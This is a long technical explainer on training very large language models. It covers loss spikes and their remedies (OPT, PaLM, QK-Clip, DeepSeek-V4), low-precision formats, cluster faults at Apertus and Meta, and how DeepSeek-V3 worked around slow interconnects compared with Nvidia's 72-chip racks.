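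Divergence limits the size of a model and its training data because it uses part of the compute budget. The developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps since then, and many precautions against divergence slow training or raise the final loss. The risk matters more in large runs because few developers could pay to restart their largest run with different settings, as they can with a small one. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 partly to avoid divergence.

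### OPT-175B: two months of restarts

Meta trained OPT-175B, a dense 175-billion-parameter model, to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, and published the code and the team's logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run of about two months on 992 A100s. The planned learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens. At the measured speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per chip, the budget equation gives 25 days for those tokens, or 33 if the measured speed counts the recomputation of activations.

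Hardware faults explain part of the difference. They forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took over 100 servers out of the run. The loss also diverged repeatedly, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Early in the run, the team also lowered the threshold for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length (the gradient norm) exceeds the threshold. The team tried replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, but switched back because the loss soon stopped improving.

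Zhang and colleagues had to choose the checkpoint carefully, because the run could already be unstable before the loss rose. They noticed that when the run diverged, the activations of the last layer also grew sharply and a number called the loss scale fell to zero.

OPT used FP16, a 16-bit format that turns numbers below about 3 × 10^-8 into zero. Many gradients are that small, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, which enlarges every gradient equally. It divides the gradients by the same factor before it updates the weights. If a scaled gradient exceeds 65,504, the largest number in FP16, the software skips the update and lowers the loss scale. When activations grow out of control, gradients overflow at one step after another and the loss scale keeps shrinking. The team restarted from checkpoints at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which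 the activations shrank again.

### PaLM: restart and skip the data

Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in the same year. According to *COPUS* (2026), the run had roughly 20 spikes. Each time, Google restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. This takes much less compute than OPT's remedy, since 20 rollbacks of 100 steps repeat only about 2,000 steps and the learning rate can stay the same.

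Skipping data makes sense if the data cause the spike, and sometimes they clearly do. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with hardly any variety, such as a single token repeated over the whole context. But skipping data did not help for long when *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested it on a model with 162 million parameters. Every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average was skipped and the optimiser's earlier state restored, yet the spikes came back later in the run. In the same project, two runs differed only in their random seed, and only one of them spiked.

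*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, attributes spikes to specific combinations of data and optimiser state. That would reconcile these results, because a batch that is harmless at most points in training can cause a spike when the model's weights are in an unstable region. Skipping the batch only postpones the spike unless the model soon leaves that region by itself.

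Ling's developers skipped only the affected update and returned its data to later batches at random, so they lost no text and avoided a restart. They also distinguished narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which sometimes pushed test scores down to the level of random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026) supports the view that narrow spikes do little harm. It compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found practically the same loss on text held back from training.

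Other developers have automated the rollback. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token. During the largest run, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but some rollbacks went much further back. The deepest in this run discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

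### Why a training step can make the model worse

The simplest explanation for a spike is a step that is too large. Suppose the loss depends on one weight, x, and has the shape of a bowl, c × x²/2, where c is the curvature. The gradient is c × x, so gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to

x − η × c × x = (1 − ηc) × x

If ηc is below 2, each step moves the weight closer to the minimum. If ηc is 2.5, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing further away each time, and the loss more than doubles at every step.

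In a real model, the curvature changes as the weights move, so a spike can end by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two weights whose product must match a target. With a learning rate of 0.95, the limit on the curvature is 2/0.95, or about 2.11. Training starts above this limit, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The jumps then carry the weights to a region where the curvature is 2.01, and training settles. At a still higher learning rate, training would diverge. Researchers do not yet know whether spikes in large runs arise in this way.

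The formula explains why OPT's lower learning rate helped, since training with a smaller η stays stable at higher curvature. K2-Horizon also provides some indirect evidence that a lower rate helps. In its smallest run, where the learning rate declined steadily, 91 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, the share was 43 to 67 per cent.

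However, a much lower learning rate can also make a model worse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that it prevented spikes in a family of chemistry models, but they learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Changing the architecture and Adam worked better. Adam divides each correction by the root of the average squared gradient. If the gradients suddenly grow, this average lags behind and the correction is too large for a few steps. The developers made the average respond faster and normalised the vectors before each part of a layer instead of after it, and the spikes stopped.

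### Attention scores and QK-Clip

Sudden large gradients can originate in attention. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. It scores each pair by taking the dot product of the query and key and dividing by the square root of their dimension. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

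The scores depend on the product of the query weights and the key weights, so they can grow quickly. If both sets of weights grow by 10 per cent, the scores grow by 21 per cent. Now suppose that two tokens compete for attention and their scores differ by Δ. The token with the higher score gets the share

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

When two attention scores differ by 2, the larger gets 88 per cent of the weight. When they differ by 20, it gets all but two billionths, and the softmax is saturated. The gradient through the softmax is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is now almost zero, so training can hardly correct the query and key weights through this pair.

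When two large scores are almost equal, however, p × (1 − p) is close to its maximum of 1/4, and the gradient also grows with the length of the keys and queries, which have become very long. At scores around 1,000, a 1 per cent change in one score moves it by 10, enough to shift nearly all the attention to one of the two tokens. At scores around 10, the same relative change would shift only 2.5 per cent of the attention. Most tokens therefore produce almost no gradient, while a few produce a very large one. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the largest score grows steadily during training until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike.

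The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into this problem while preparing to train Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. In the company's earlier tests, models had learned more from the same amount of text and compute with Muon than with Adam, but attention scores also grew out of control more often with Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the largest score soon passed 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion parameters.

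Two existing remedies did not suit K2. Capping the scores after the dot product lets the queries and keys keep growing. Normalising the queries and keys before the dot product would control the scores, but it needs the full keys, which K2's compressed form of attention never assembles during inference.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights themselves. During the forward pass the software records the largest score S in each head. After the optimiser has updated the weights, it compares S with a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, and calculates

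γ = min(1, τ / S)

The software then multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by the square root of γ. If the largest score was 400, γ is 0.25, so the software halves both sets of weights and the same text would now give a score of 100. Heads below the limit have a γ of 1 and stay unchanged. Moonshot adjusted heads individually because only a few showed exploding scores and it wanted to interfere with training as little as possible. All heads share the part of K2's keys that carries information about position, so the software leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the head's query weights by the full γ instead.

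In the final run, the largest score quickly hit the limit of 100, then fell into a normal range after about 30 per cent of the steps. Moonshot never had to adjust the limit. The company reports that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its published loss curve, which plots every step unsmoothed except for the very beginning, which it omits, shows no spikes.

This is good evidence that a trillion-parameter model can train smoothly with QK-Clip, but weaker evidence that QK-Clip was why it did, because Moonshot reports no run of the same size without it. The test model's scores do suggest that K2 needed some kind of limit. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports growing scores in training with Muon, and it adopts the same method. QK-Clip adds little traffic because the chips only have to share one maximum score per head.

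### Fewer bits, less room for outliers

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the memory and traffic for each number and doubles the arithmetic rate of an H100, and 4-bit numbers halve the memory again. The training state shrinks less, because 12 of the 16 bytes usually counted per parameter are 32-bit numbers that the optimiser needs. Using 8-bit weights and gradients would only reduce the total to 14 bytes. Activations and messages benefit more. DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sends token vectors to the experts at 8 bits per number and collects the results at 16, which takes 3 bytes per number instead of 4.

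Formats with fewer bits are less precise. A common 8-bit format has eight steps between 1 and 2, so rounding can change a number by about 6 per cent. The usual 4-bit format can represent eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software scales each block of numbers so that the largest becomes 6. Any number less than 1/24 of the largest then falls below 0.25 and is rounded to zero, so a single outlier can turn most of its block into zeros.

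This leaves less room for the growth in activations that precedes many spikes. An activation 100 times larger than its neighbours does no damage by itself at 16 bits, but in a 4-bit block it causes them to be rounded to zero. Developers therefore keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. The K2-Horizon team multiplied in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, which avoids the overflows that occurred in OPT's training. It kept the main copy of the weights and the sums of the gradients at 32 bits. DeepSeek-V4's attention uses 4-bit arithmetic to rank earlier passages and pick those a token should attend to, so a rounding error there matters only if it changes the selection.

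### DeepSeek-V4: outliers in the experts

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports considerable instability in training both this model and its smaller version. Rollbacks restored stable training for a while, but the loss spikes returned. DeepSeek found that the spikes consistently occurred together with outliers in the expert layers, and that the router, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

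DeepSeek dealt with the router by having it use slightly outdated weights, a method called Anticipatory Routing. Normally the current weights determine both which experts a token goes to and what those experts calculate, so a bad update disturbs both at once. With Anticipatory Routing, the software fetches each batch some steps early, chooses the experts with the weights of that moment and stores the choice. When it later trains on the batch, it uses the stored choice and does everything else with the current weights.

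The method makes each step take about 20 per cent longer. If DeepSeek had used it throughout, the same cluster would have processed only 27.5 trillion tokens in the time it took to process 33 trillion. The software therefore turns it on only after a spike, once it has rolled training back a short way, and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek says the overall delay was negligible.

DeepSeek's other measure limits the outliers directly. Each expert multiplies two intermediate values, and DeepSeek limited one to between −10 and 10 and the other to at most 10, which keeps their product roughly between −100 and 100. It kept these limits throughout the run and reports that they did not make the model worse. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip, because V4's attention allows queries and keys to be normalised before the dot product. The company says that the measures for the experts work in practice,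 but that it cannot yet explain why in theory.

### Apertus: instability from the software around the model

Public institutions in Switzerland trained Apertus, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, on the Alps supercomputer. The largest model took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems engineers had to fix, many of them largely unrelated to the model, before training ran reliably on up to 4,096 GPUs.

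Some faults stopped jobs altogether. A timing error in the Linux kernel frequently crashed servers during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version the centre had validated still contained it. The operating system also cached files in GPU memory and did not always clear them to make room for training data, so chips ran out of memory at random. A fault in Nvidia's runtime compiler caused occasional crashes at start-up, which became almost certain on large jobs. If each GPU had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a crash, for example, a job on 4,096 GPUs would start successfully less than 2 per cent of the time.

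Other faults made training speed erratic. Network control messages travelled in the wrong priority class and got stuck behind bulk traffic, which slowed exchanges between large groups of chips. Unrelated jobs competed for the same storage, so the team moved the training data to faster drives. It also merged many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones to reduce total latency.

One fault in Nvidia's Megatron-LM software delayed the calculation of gradients for the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Gradient norms rose late in training and destabilised large runs. The rise ended when the engineers removed the delay. Growing gradients are also a typical sign of too high a learning rate, so a team could easily have lowered the rate instead, which would have slowed learning without fixing the fault.

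After the repairs, the 70-billion-parameter model trained at about 723 tokens per second on each GPU, an MFU of roughly 31 per cent. Scaling from 32 to 4,096 GPUs with a constant batch size retained about 80 per cent of the speed per GPU. At full scale a step took less than six seconds. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so a crash lost at most about 24 minutes of work, plus the time to restart.

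### What small runs can predict

Small runs help find known causes of instability. Zhang and colleagues excluded several parts of a public text collection from OPT's training data because they increased the risk of gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The K2-Horizon team found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, and used this rule to set the rates for its large models. Researchers have also reproduced the growth of attention scores in small models and measured how it depends on the learning rate.

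Small runs are less reliable as evidence that a large one will be safe. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* found no explosion of attention scores in a 160-million-parameter model, whereas Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter model had one. The smaller model also normalised its queries and keys, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The chemistry models mentioned above began to have loss spikes when their developers moved to larger datasets, with larger batches and more steps. A test on a few servers would probably have missed most of the faults that delayed Apertus.

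K2-Horizon allows a more direct comparison because its developers counted spikes the same way for all six models. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same basic recipe. The 36B and 375B models are mixtures of experts. The spike counts below include spikes in parts of the run that the team later discarded, and the rollback counts include rollbacks made for reasons other than spikes.

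| Model | Spikes | Spikes per trillion tokens | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 67 | 13 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 226 | 10 | 1 |
| 7B | 509 | 23 | 43 |
| 32B | 105 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B (4B active) | 33 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 375B (23B active) | 376 | 25 | 40 |

The loss curves of the four models trained on the same data were nearly identical after rescaling, so a small run could be used to predict the general course of a larger one well. But smaller runs were not a reliable guide to the number of spikes. The 7B model had almost five times as many as the 32B model and 15 times as many as the 36B mixture of experts. A developer extrapolating from the 7B model would have expected far too many spikes in the 32B model, while relying on the 36B model would have left them unprepared for the 375B model.

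Monitoring a training run gives little warning of a loss spike. In the K2-Horizon runs, the gradient norm helped predict a spike only in the ten steps before it.

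## DeepSeek-V3 on slow links and on fast ones

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia has since used the model as a benchmark for its newest systems, in which 72 chips share one fast network. Comparing training speeds on the two systems gives an estimate of how much the links matter, although the chips and software also changed.

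### How tokens reach their experts

V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each of these 58 layers has 256 experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks eight. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip, so most of the chosen experts were on a different chip from the token.

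The exchange has two parts. In the dispatch, each chip sends its tokens' vectors to the chips that hold the chosen experts. In the combine, those chips send the experts' results back, and the token's own chip adds them up. Engineers call each part an all-to-all exchange, because every chip in the group has something to send to nearly every other. The backward pass needs two more of these exchanges per layer, so each token goes through 232 in one training step.

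*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia, gives a formula for how many numbers each chip sends in one exchange:

numbers sent = T × K × h × (E − 1) / E

Here T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of a token's vector and E the number of chips that share the experts. V3's vectors have 7,168 numbers. With 4,096 tokens on each chip, each exchange moves 231 million numbers. The dispatch uses 8 bits per number, for a total of 231 megabytes, and the combine uses 16 bits, for 462 megabytes. Sending all of this over the cluster network at 50 gigabytes per second would take 14 milliseconds. The chosen experts' arithmetic for the same tokens takes 1.5 milliseconds at an H800's peak 8-bit speed.

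Communication weighs so heavily because each expert does little work on a token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put training at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3 405B. *DeepSeek-V4* derives how much arithmetic an expert does per byte received or returned. An expert has three matrices, each with h × d weights, where d is the expert's inner width, so it does 6 × h × d FLOP per token in the forward pass. With the same 8-bit dispatch and 16-bit combine, the exchange moves 3 × h bytes. Dividing the two gives

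FLOP per byte = 2 × d

The length of the token's vector cancels out, so the arithmetic per byte of traffic depends only on the expert's width. V3's experts are 2,048 wide and do 4,096 FLOP per byte. Four experts of twice the width would do the same arithmetic as V3's eight with half the traffic. But models with many narrow experts learn more from the same compute, so developers accept the extra communication.

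The balance between computation and communication is better in a real run than this formula suggests, because the chips also calculate attention and the backward pass does twice the arithmetic for about the same traffic. Even so, DeepSeek found that V3's communication took about as long as its computation, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time. Nvidia's Megatron team estimates that unoptimised exchanges can take up to 60 per cent of training time in models like V3.

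### What the export rules cut

Nvidia designed the H800 to satisfy US export rules for China. Zhao and colleagues report that its NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, is 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek could use about 160 of the 200 gigabytes per second available in each direction. The H800 has the same peak rate as the H100 for the arithmetic used in AI training, so the restriction slowed only the exchange of data between chips in a server.

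Each chip also connected to the rest of the cluster through its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand link, which carries 50 gigabytes per second in theory and about 40 in practice. NVLink was therefore about four times as fast as the cluster network, compared with nine times for an H100.

DeepSeek divided the cluster network into eight separate planes and connected each of a server's eight chips to a different one. This design needs only two layers of switches to connect up to 16,384 chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. V3 trained at practically the same speed on it as on a single-plane network. But DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 chips, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to policy and regulatory constraints.

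### Working around the slow links

DeepSeek restricted the router so that each token's eight experts are on at most four of the eight servers. The router first ranks the servers by the scores of their best experts for that token, then chooses experts from the top four. The token's vector crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink carries it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Without this forwarding, a token could need eight transfers over InfiniBand.

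The limit of four servers accounts for only part of the saving. If each token went to random experts, those experts would be spread over 5.3 servers on average. Sending each server only one copy of a token already reduces the number of transfers, and the limit removes about a quarter of those that remain. NVLink can also deliver 3.2 copies in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. DeepSeek calculates that it could have used up to 13 experts per token in the same communication time.

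V3's training used no tensor parallelism, which would have put too much traffic on the H800's slower NVLink. Llama 3's tensor-parallel traffic, about 240 gigabytes per chip per step, would take at least 1.2 seconds on an H800, compared with 0.5 on an H100. To fit the model into memory without splitting its matrices, DeepSeek stored many activations at 8 bits and recomputed others, and it kept Adam's two averages at 16 bits instead of 32.

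To hide the remaining traffic, DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another and divides both into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. While the tokens of one microbatch are in transit, the chip computes on the other. DualPipe gets these pairs by feeding microbatches into both ends of the 16-stage pipeline. Each chip therefore holds two sets of layers, which doubles the memory needed for weights. The chips had room for this because DeepSeek had spread the experts over so many of them.

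The pipeline bubble took up 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, or about 10 per cent. A batch contained 15,360 sequences, or 120 for each chip in a pipeline stage. With one sequence per microbatch, the formula for a simple pipeline gives nearly the same idle share, 11 per cent. DualPipe's main benefit therefore probably came from overlapping the exchanges between experts with computation.

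Hiding the traffic still took up part of each processor. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the cores that do its calculations, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them (15 per cent) for sending, forwarding and receiving tokens. The matrix units in those 20 cores went unused.

DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. It gave every group of 128 activations its own scaling factor, so that an outlier could reduce precision only within its own group. The H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. In trials with two smaller models over about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training.

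For the exchanges to run smoothly, all experts must also receive similar numbers of tokens. DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score, and the router used the corrected score only to choose experts. After every step, the software lowered the correction slightly for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. DeepSeek reports that the load stayed balanced throughout training and that it never dropped tokens, whereas some earlier systems dropped them when an expert was full.

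### How fast the H800s ran

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the budget equation gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pre-training, less than a tenth of Llama 3 405B's. DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips, which means each chip averaged about 343 teraFLOP/s of necessary work.

The total of 2.664 million GPU hours is exactly the 180,000 that DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens, multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens in the training run. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from a measured speed, so it may leave out interruptions. Those interruptions may have been short, since DeepSeek says it never had to roll training back and finished in less than two months.

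Zhao and colleagues give 385 or 432 teraFLOP/s for the same training speed, depending on how they count attention operations. Nvidia's benchmarks use another counting method. The table shows the results of four methods, including these three, for V3's speed of 1,542 tokens per second per chip.

| What counts as work | Billion FLOP per token | TeraFLOP/s per H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Six times the active parameters | 222 | 343 |
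| DeepSeek, attention to earlier tokens only | 250 | 385 |
| Nvidia's benchmark | 260 | 401 |
| DeepSeek, the full attention matrix | 280 | 432 |

A language model needs only half of the full attention matrix, because tokens don't attend to later tokens. Nvidia's count appears to include a small extra module that V3 used in training to predict a second token.

DeepSeek's figures correspond to an MFU of 39 or 44 per cent, similar to Llama 3's 41. But DeepSeek calculated them from the chip's 16-bit peak, although most of the multiplication ran at 8 bits. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation would be about half as high. Nvidia's Megatron team found that matrix multiplication takes about 70 per cent of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50 per cent for V3. V3 also has tasks that a dense model does not, such as sorting tokens by expert.

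### A rack with 72 chips

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems extend the scale-up network from eight chips to 72. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* describes a rack with 18 trays of four chips each and nine trays of switches in the middle. Every chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. A B200 server has eight chips, so an exchange between more than eight has to use the links between servers, which carry only 50 gigabytes per second each with 400-gigabit network adapters.

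Software can treat the rack somewhat like one large server. Each chip can directly read and write the memory of any other, and the switches can add up numbers passing through them. For its V3 benchmark on the GB300, Nvidia spread each layer's experts across 32 chips and used two pipeline stages, so a full copy of the model needs 64 chips and can fit inside one rack. The exchange that would take 14 milliseconds over InfiniBand takes about 0.8 milliseconds over the rack's links.

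Only the gradient exchange between copies of the model then has to leave the rack. The cluster network is also faster than DeepSeek's, at 800 gigabits per second per chip. Nvidia reports that going from 256 to 1,024 chips reduced the speed per chip by only 1.5 per cent.

### How much the fast links add

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a speed of 1,648 teraFLOP/s per chip for pre-training V3 on 256 GB300s. Nvidia counts more operations per token than are included in the total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pre-training, so dividing that total by the speed of 2,048 chips gives too short a time, 11 days. Speeds in tokens avoid this problem. The August 2026 edition of Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results, lists 6,288 tokens per second per chip, about four times the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. At that rate, 2,048 of the newer chips would finish V3's pre-training in 13 days, or train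 the model on about 60 trillion tokens in 54 days.

These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and a benchmark is easier than a full training run. In the early 2026 tests, for example, Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The 13-day estimate also depends on the speed measured on 256 chips holding on 2,048.

Links account for only part of the gain. A B200 has more than twice the peak rate of an H800, and the newer chips have hardware that applies scaling factors to small groups of 8-bit numbers. Comparing similar chips in different systems helps isolate the effect of the links. An earlier edition of Nvidia's *Performance* lists V3 results for the B300, which comes in servers of eight, and the GB300, which puts the same generation of chip into racks of 72. Both results use the same software release, number format and batch size.

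| System | Software | Tokens per second and chip | Days for V3 on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, servers of 8 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1,542 | 54 |
| B300, servers of 8 | Nvidia, early 2026 | 3,099 | 27 |
| GB300, racks of 72 | Nvidia, early 2026 | 4,691 | 18 |
| GB300, racks of 72 | Nvidia, August 2026 | 6,288 | 13 |

Moving from servers to racks made training about 1.5 times as fast, and the same comparison between the B200 and GB200 gives a factor of 1.4. Differences between the chips probably explain little of the speedup. Qwen3 30B, a mixture of experts small enough to train on eight chips, ran only 3 per cent faster on the GB300 than on the B300, and with eight chips neither system needs the slower network.

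Nvidia's results for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, show more directly the effect of moving the exchange outside the server. With the experts spread over 64 B300s in eight servers, each chip reached 228 teraFLOP/s. When Nvidia kept each set of experts within one server, the speed rose to 412 teraFLOP/s. GB300s in a rack reached 526 teraFLOP/s per chip with the experts spread over 64 chips. The two B300 results come from successive software releases, but the GB300 result barely changed between those releases, so the layout probably explains the B300 speedup.

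Keeping the experts within one server avoids the slow links, but each chip then has to hold more of them. On B300s, Nvidia put 32 of V3's experts per layer on each chip, compared with eight on GB300s. It also used 16 pipeline stages instead of two, presumably to fit the model into memory. The 1.5-fold difference therefore already reflects a layout adapted to slower links, and it would probably be larger if both systems used the same layout.

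Software can matter as much as links. Nvidia's September 2025 software release processed 1,297 tokens per second per chip on 1,024 H100s, 16 per cent fewer than DeepSeek had managed on H800s, which have less than half the NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek had written its software for one model and one cluster, and might have gone faster still on H100s.

The same caution applies to the threefold gain "in a single generation" that Nvidia claims for the GB300 over the GB200. Nvidia compares the GB300's 1,648 teraFLOP/s with an earlier GB200 result of 606. With the August 2026 software, the GB200 reaches 1,276, so the GB300 is only about 28 per cent faster. Links cannot explain that difference, since SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* lists the same NVLink generation and 72 chips for both.

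### DeepSeek-V4: enough bandwidth, not as much as possible

For V4, DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and redesigned how it splits the model. Its new software divides the experts into small groups, or waves. A chip starts calculating a wave as soon as the tokens for that wave have arrived. While it calculates, it receives the tokens for the next wave and sends back the results of experts that have finished.

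A single program on the chip handles the arithmetic and the transfers together. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend processors, and reports that inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with well-optimised separate programs, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases that need quick responses, such as generating text for reinforcement learning. Pre-training may benefit less, because waves help most with small batches and pre-training uses large ones.

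*DeepSeek-V4* argues that chip makers should not raise link bandwidth indefinitely. In V4's expert layers, communication takes less total time than computation, so the software can hide it completely. V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 wide, 1.5 times as wide as V3's, and do 6,144 FLOP per byte communicated. One gigabyte per second of bandwidth is therefore enough for 6.1 teraFLOP/s of expert computation. DeepSeek says that devoting more of the chip to links beyond that point brings diminishing returns.

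By this formula, the 900 gigabytes per second in Nvidia's racks can support about 5,500 teraFLOP/s, more than a B200's 8-bit peak of about 4,500. A 400-gigabit connection can support only about 300 teraFLOP/s. DeepSeek's argument therefore gives little reason to speed up NVLink without also speeding up the chips, but it does not imply that an ordinary cluster network would be enough for a model like V4. Sending only one copy of each token per server, as V3 did, reduces the bandwidth needed, and so does the additional arithmetic in attention and the backward pass.

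V4's optimiser, Muon, created another communication problem. Adam is easy to shard because each chip can update any slice of a matrix on its own, but Muon needs the gradient of the whole matrix. DeepSeek therefore assigned complete matrices to chips and padded the smaller shares to equal size, which typically took less than 10 per cent more memory. For the parts of the model outside the experts, it let some groups of chips repeat the same update instead of spreading the work further.

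### What DeepSeek wants from chip makers

The most important request in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is for a separate communication processor, which would free the 20 cores on each chip that V3's training reserved for communication. DeepSeek also wants software to be able to treat NVLink and the cluster network as one network. A program could then specify several chips to receive a vector, and the hardware would copy and forward it. DeepSeek's own code currently has to do the copying and forwarding.

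Several requests concern 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek asks for matrix units that add up products more precisely and apply the scaling factors themselves. Zhao and colleagues cite Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, as an example of such scaling. DeepSeek also asks for chips that convert numbers to 8 bits while moving them. An H800 has to read the 16-bit activations from memory, write the 8-bit versions back and read those again before multiplying them.

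Compression in the network hardware could reduce traffic further. Zhao and colleagues developed an 8-bit format that stores the logarithms of numbers, and it gave better results than the usual 8-bit formats in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. They did not use it for V3 because encoding and decoding would have added an overhead of 50 to 100 per cent to the exchange. They also ask for better protection against silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without raising an error, and for diagnostic tools that let customers check their chips.

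With V4, DeepSeek added requests that come from running arithmetic, memory and network at the same time. When all three are at full load, the chip can reach its power limit and slow down, so DeepSeek asks for more power headroom. It also asks for faster signals between chips. In V4's dispatch, each chip fetches the tokens it needs from the others, because notifying the receiving chip of every small delivery would take too long.

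## Meta's runs on 32,000 and 100,000 chips: failures and restarts

In synchronous training, one broken part can stop every chip, so a larger cluster stops more often even if its parts are just as reliable. If each part fails on average once in a time M and the job needs n of them, the average time between failures is M/n. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the links between chips and the network. If each link fails once in five years, a server with eight links goes more than seven months between link failures, but a cluster with 100,000 links has one about every 26 minutes. Unless the network can route around the failed link, the whole job has to restart.

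The share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps is called its effective training time. If interruptions come every T minutes and each one costs R minutes, then

effective training time = 1 − R / T

The supply side of the budget equation shrinks by this factor. T falls as a cluster grows, and at Meta R has also risen.

### Interruptions on 16,384 and 32,000 chips

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades or changes to the data. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the unplanned interruptions. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to do significant work on only three. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of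 the elapsed time on useful training.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones for Llama 3. With eight chips per server, the later job was interrupted every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than Llama 3, on a cluster twice the size. Effective training time was 95 to 97 per cent, which means the job lost between five and eight minutes to each interruption.

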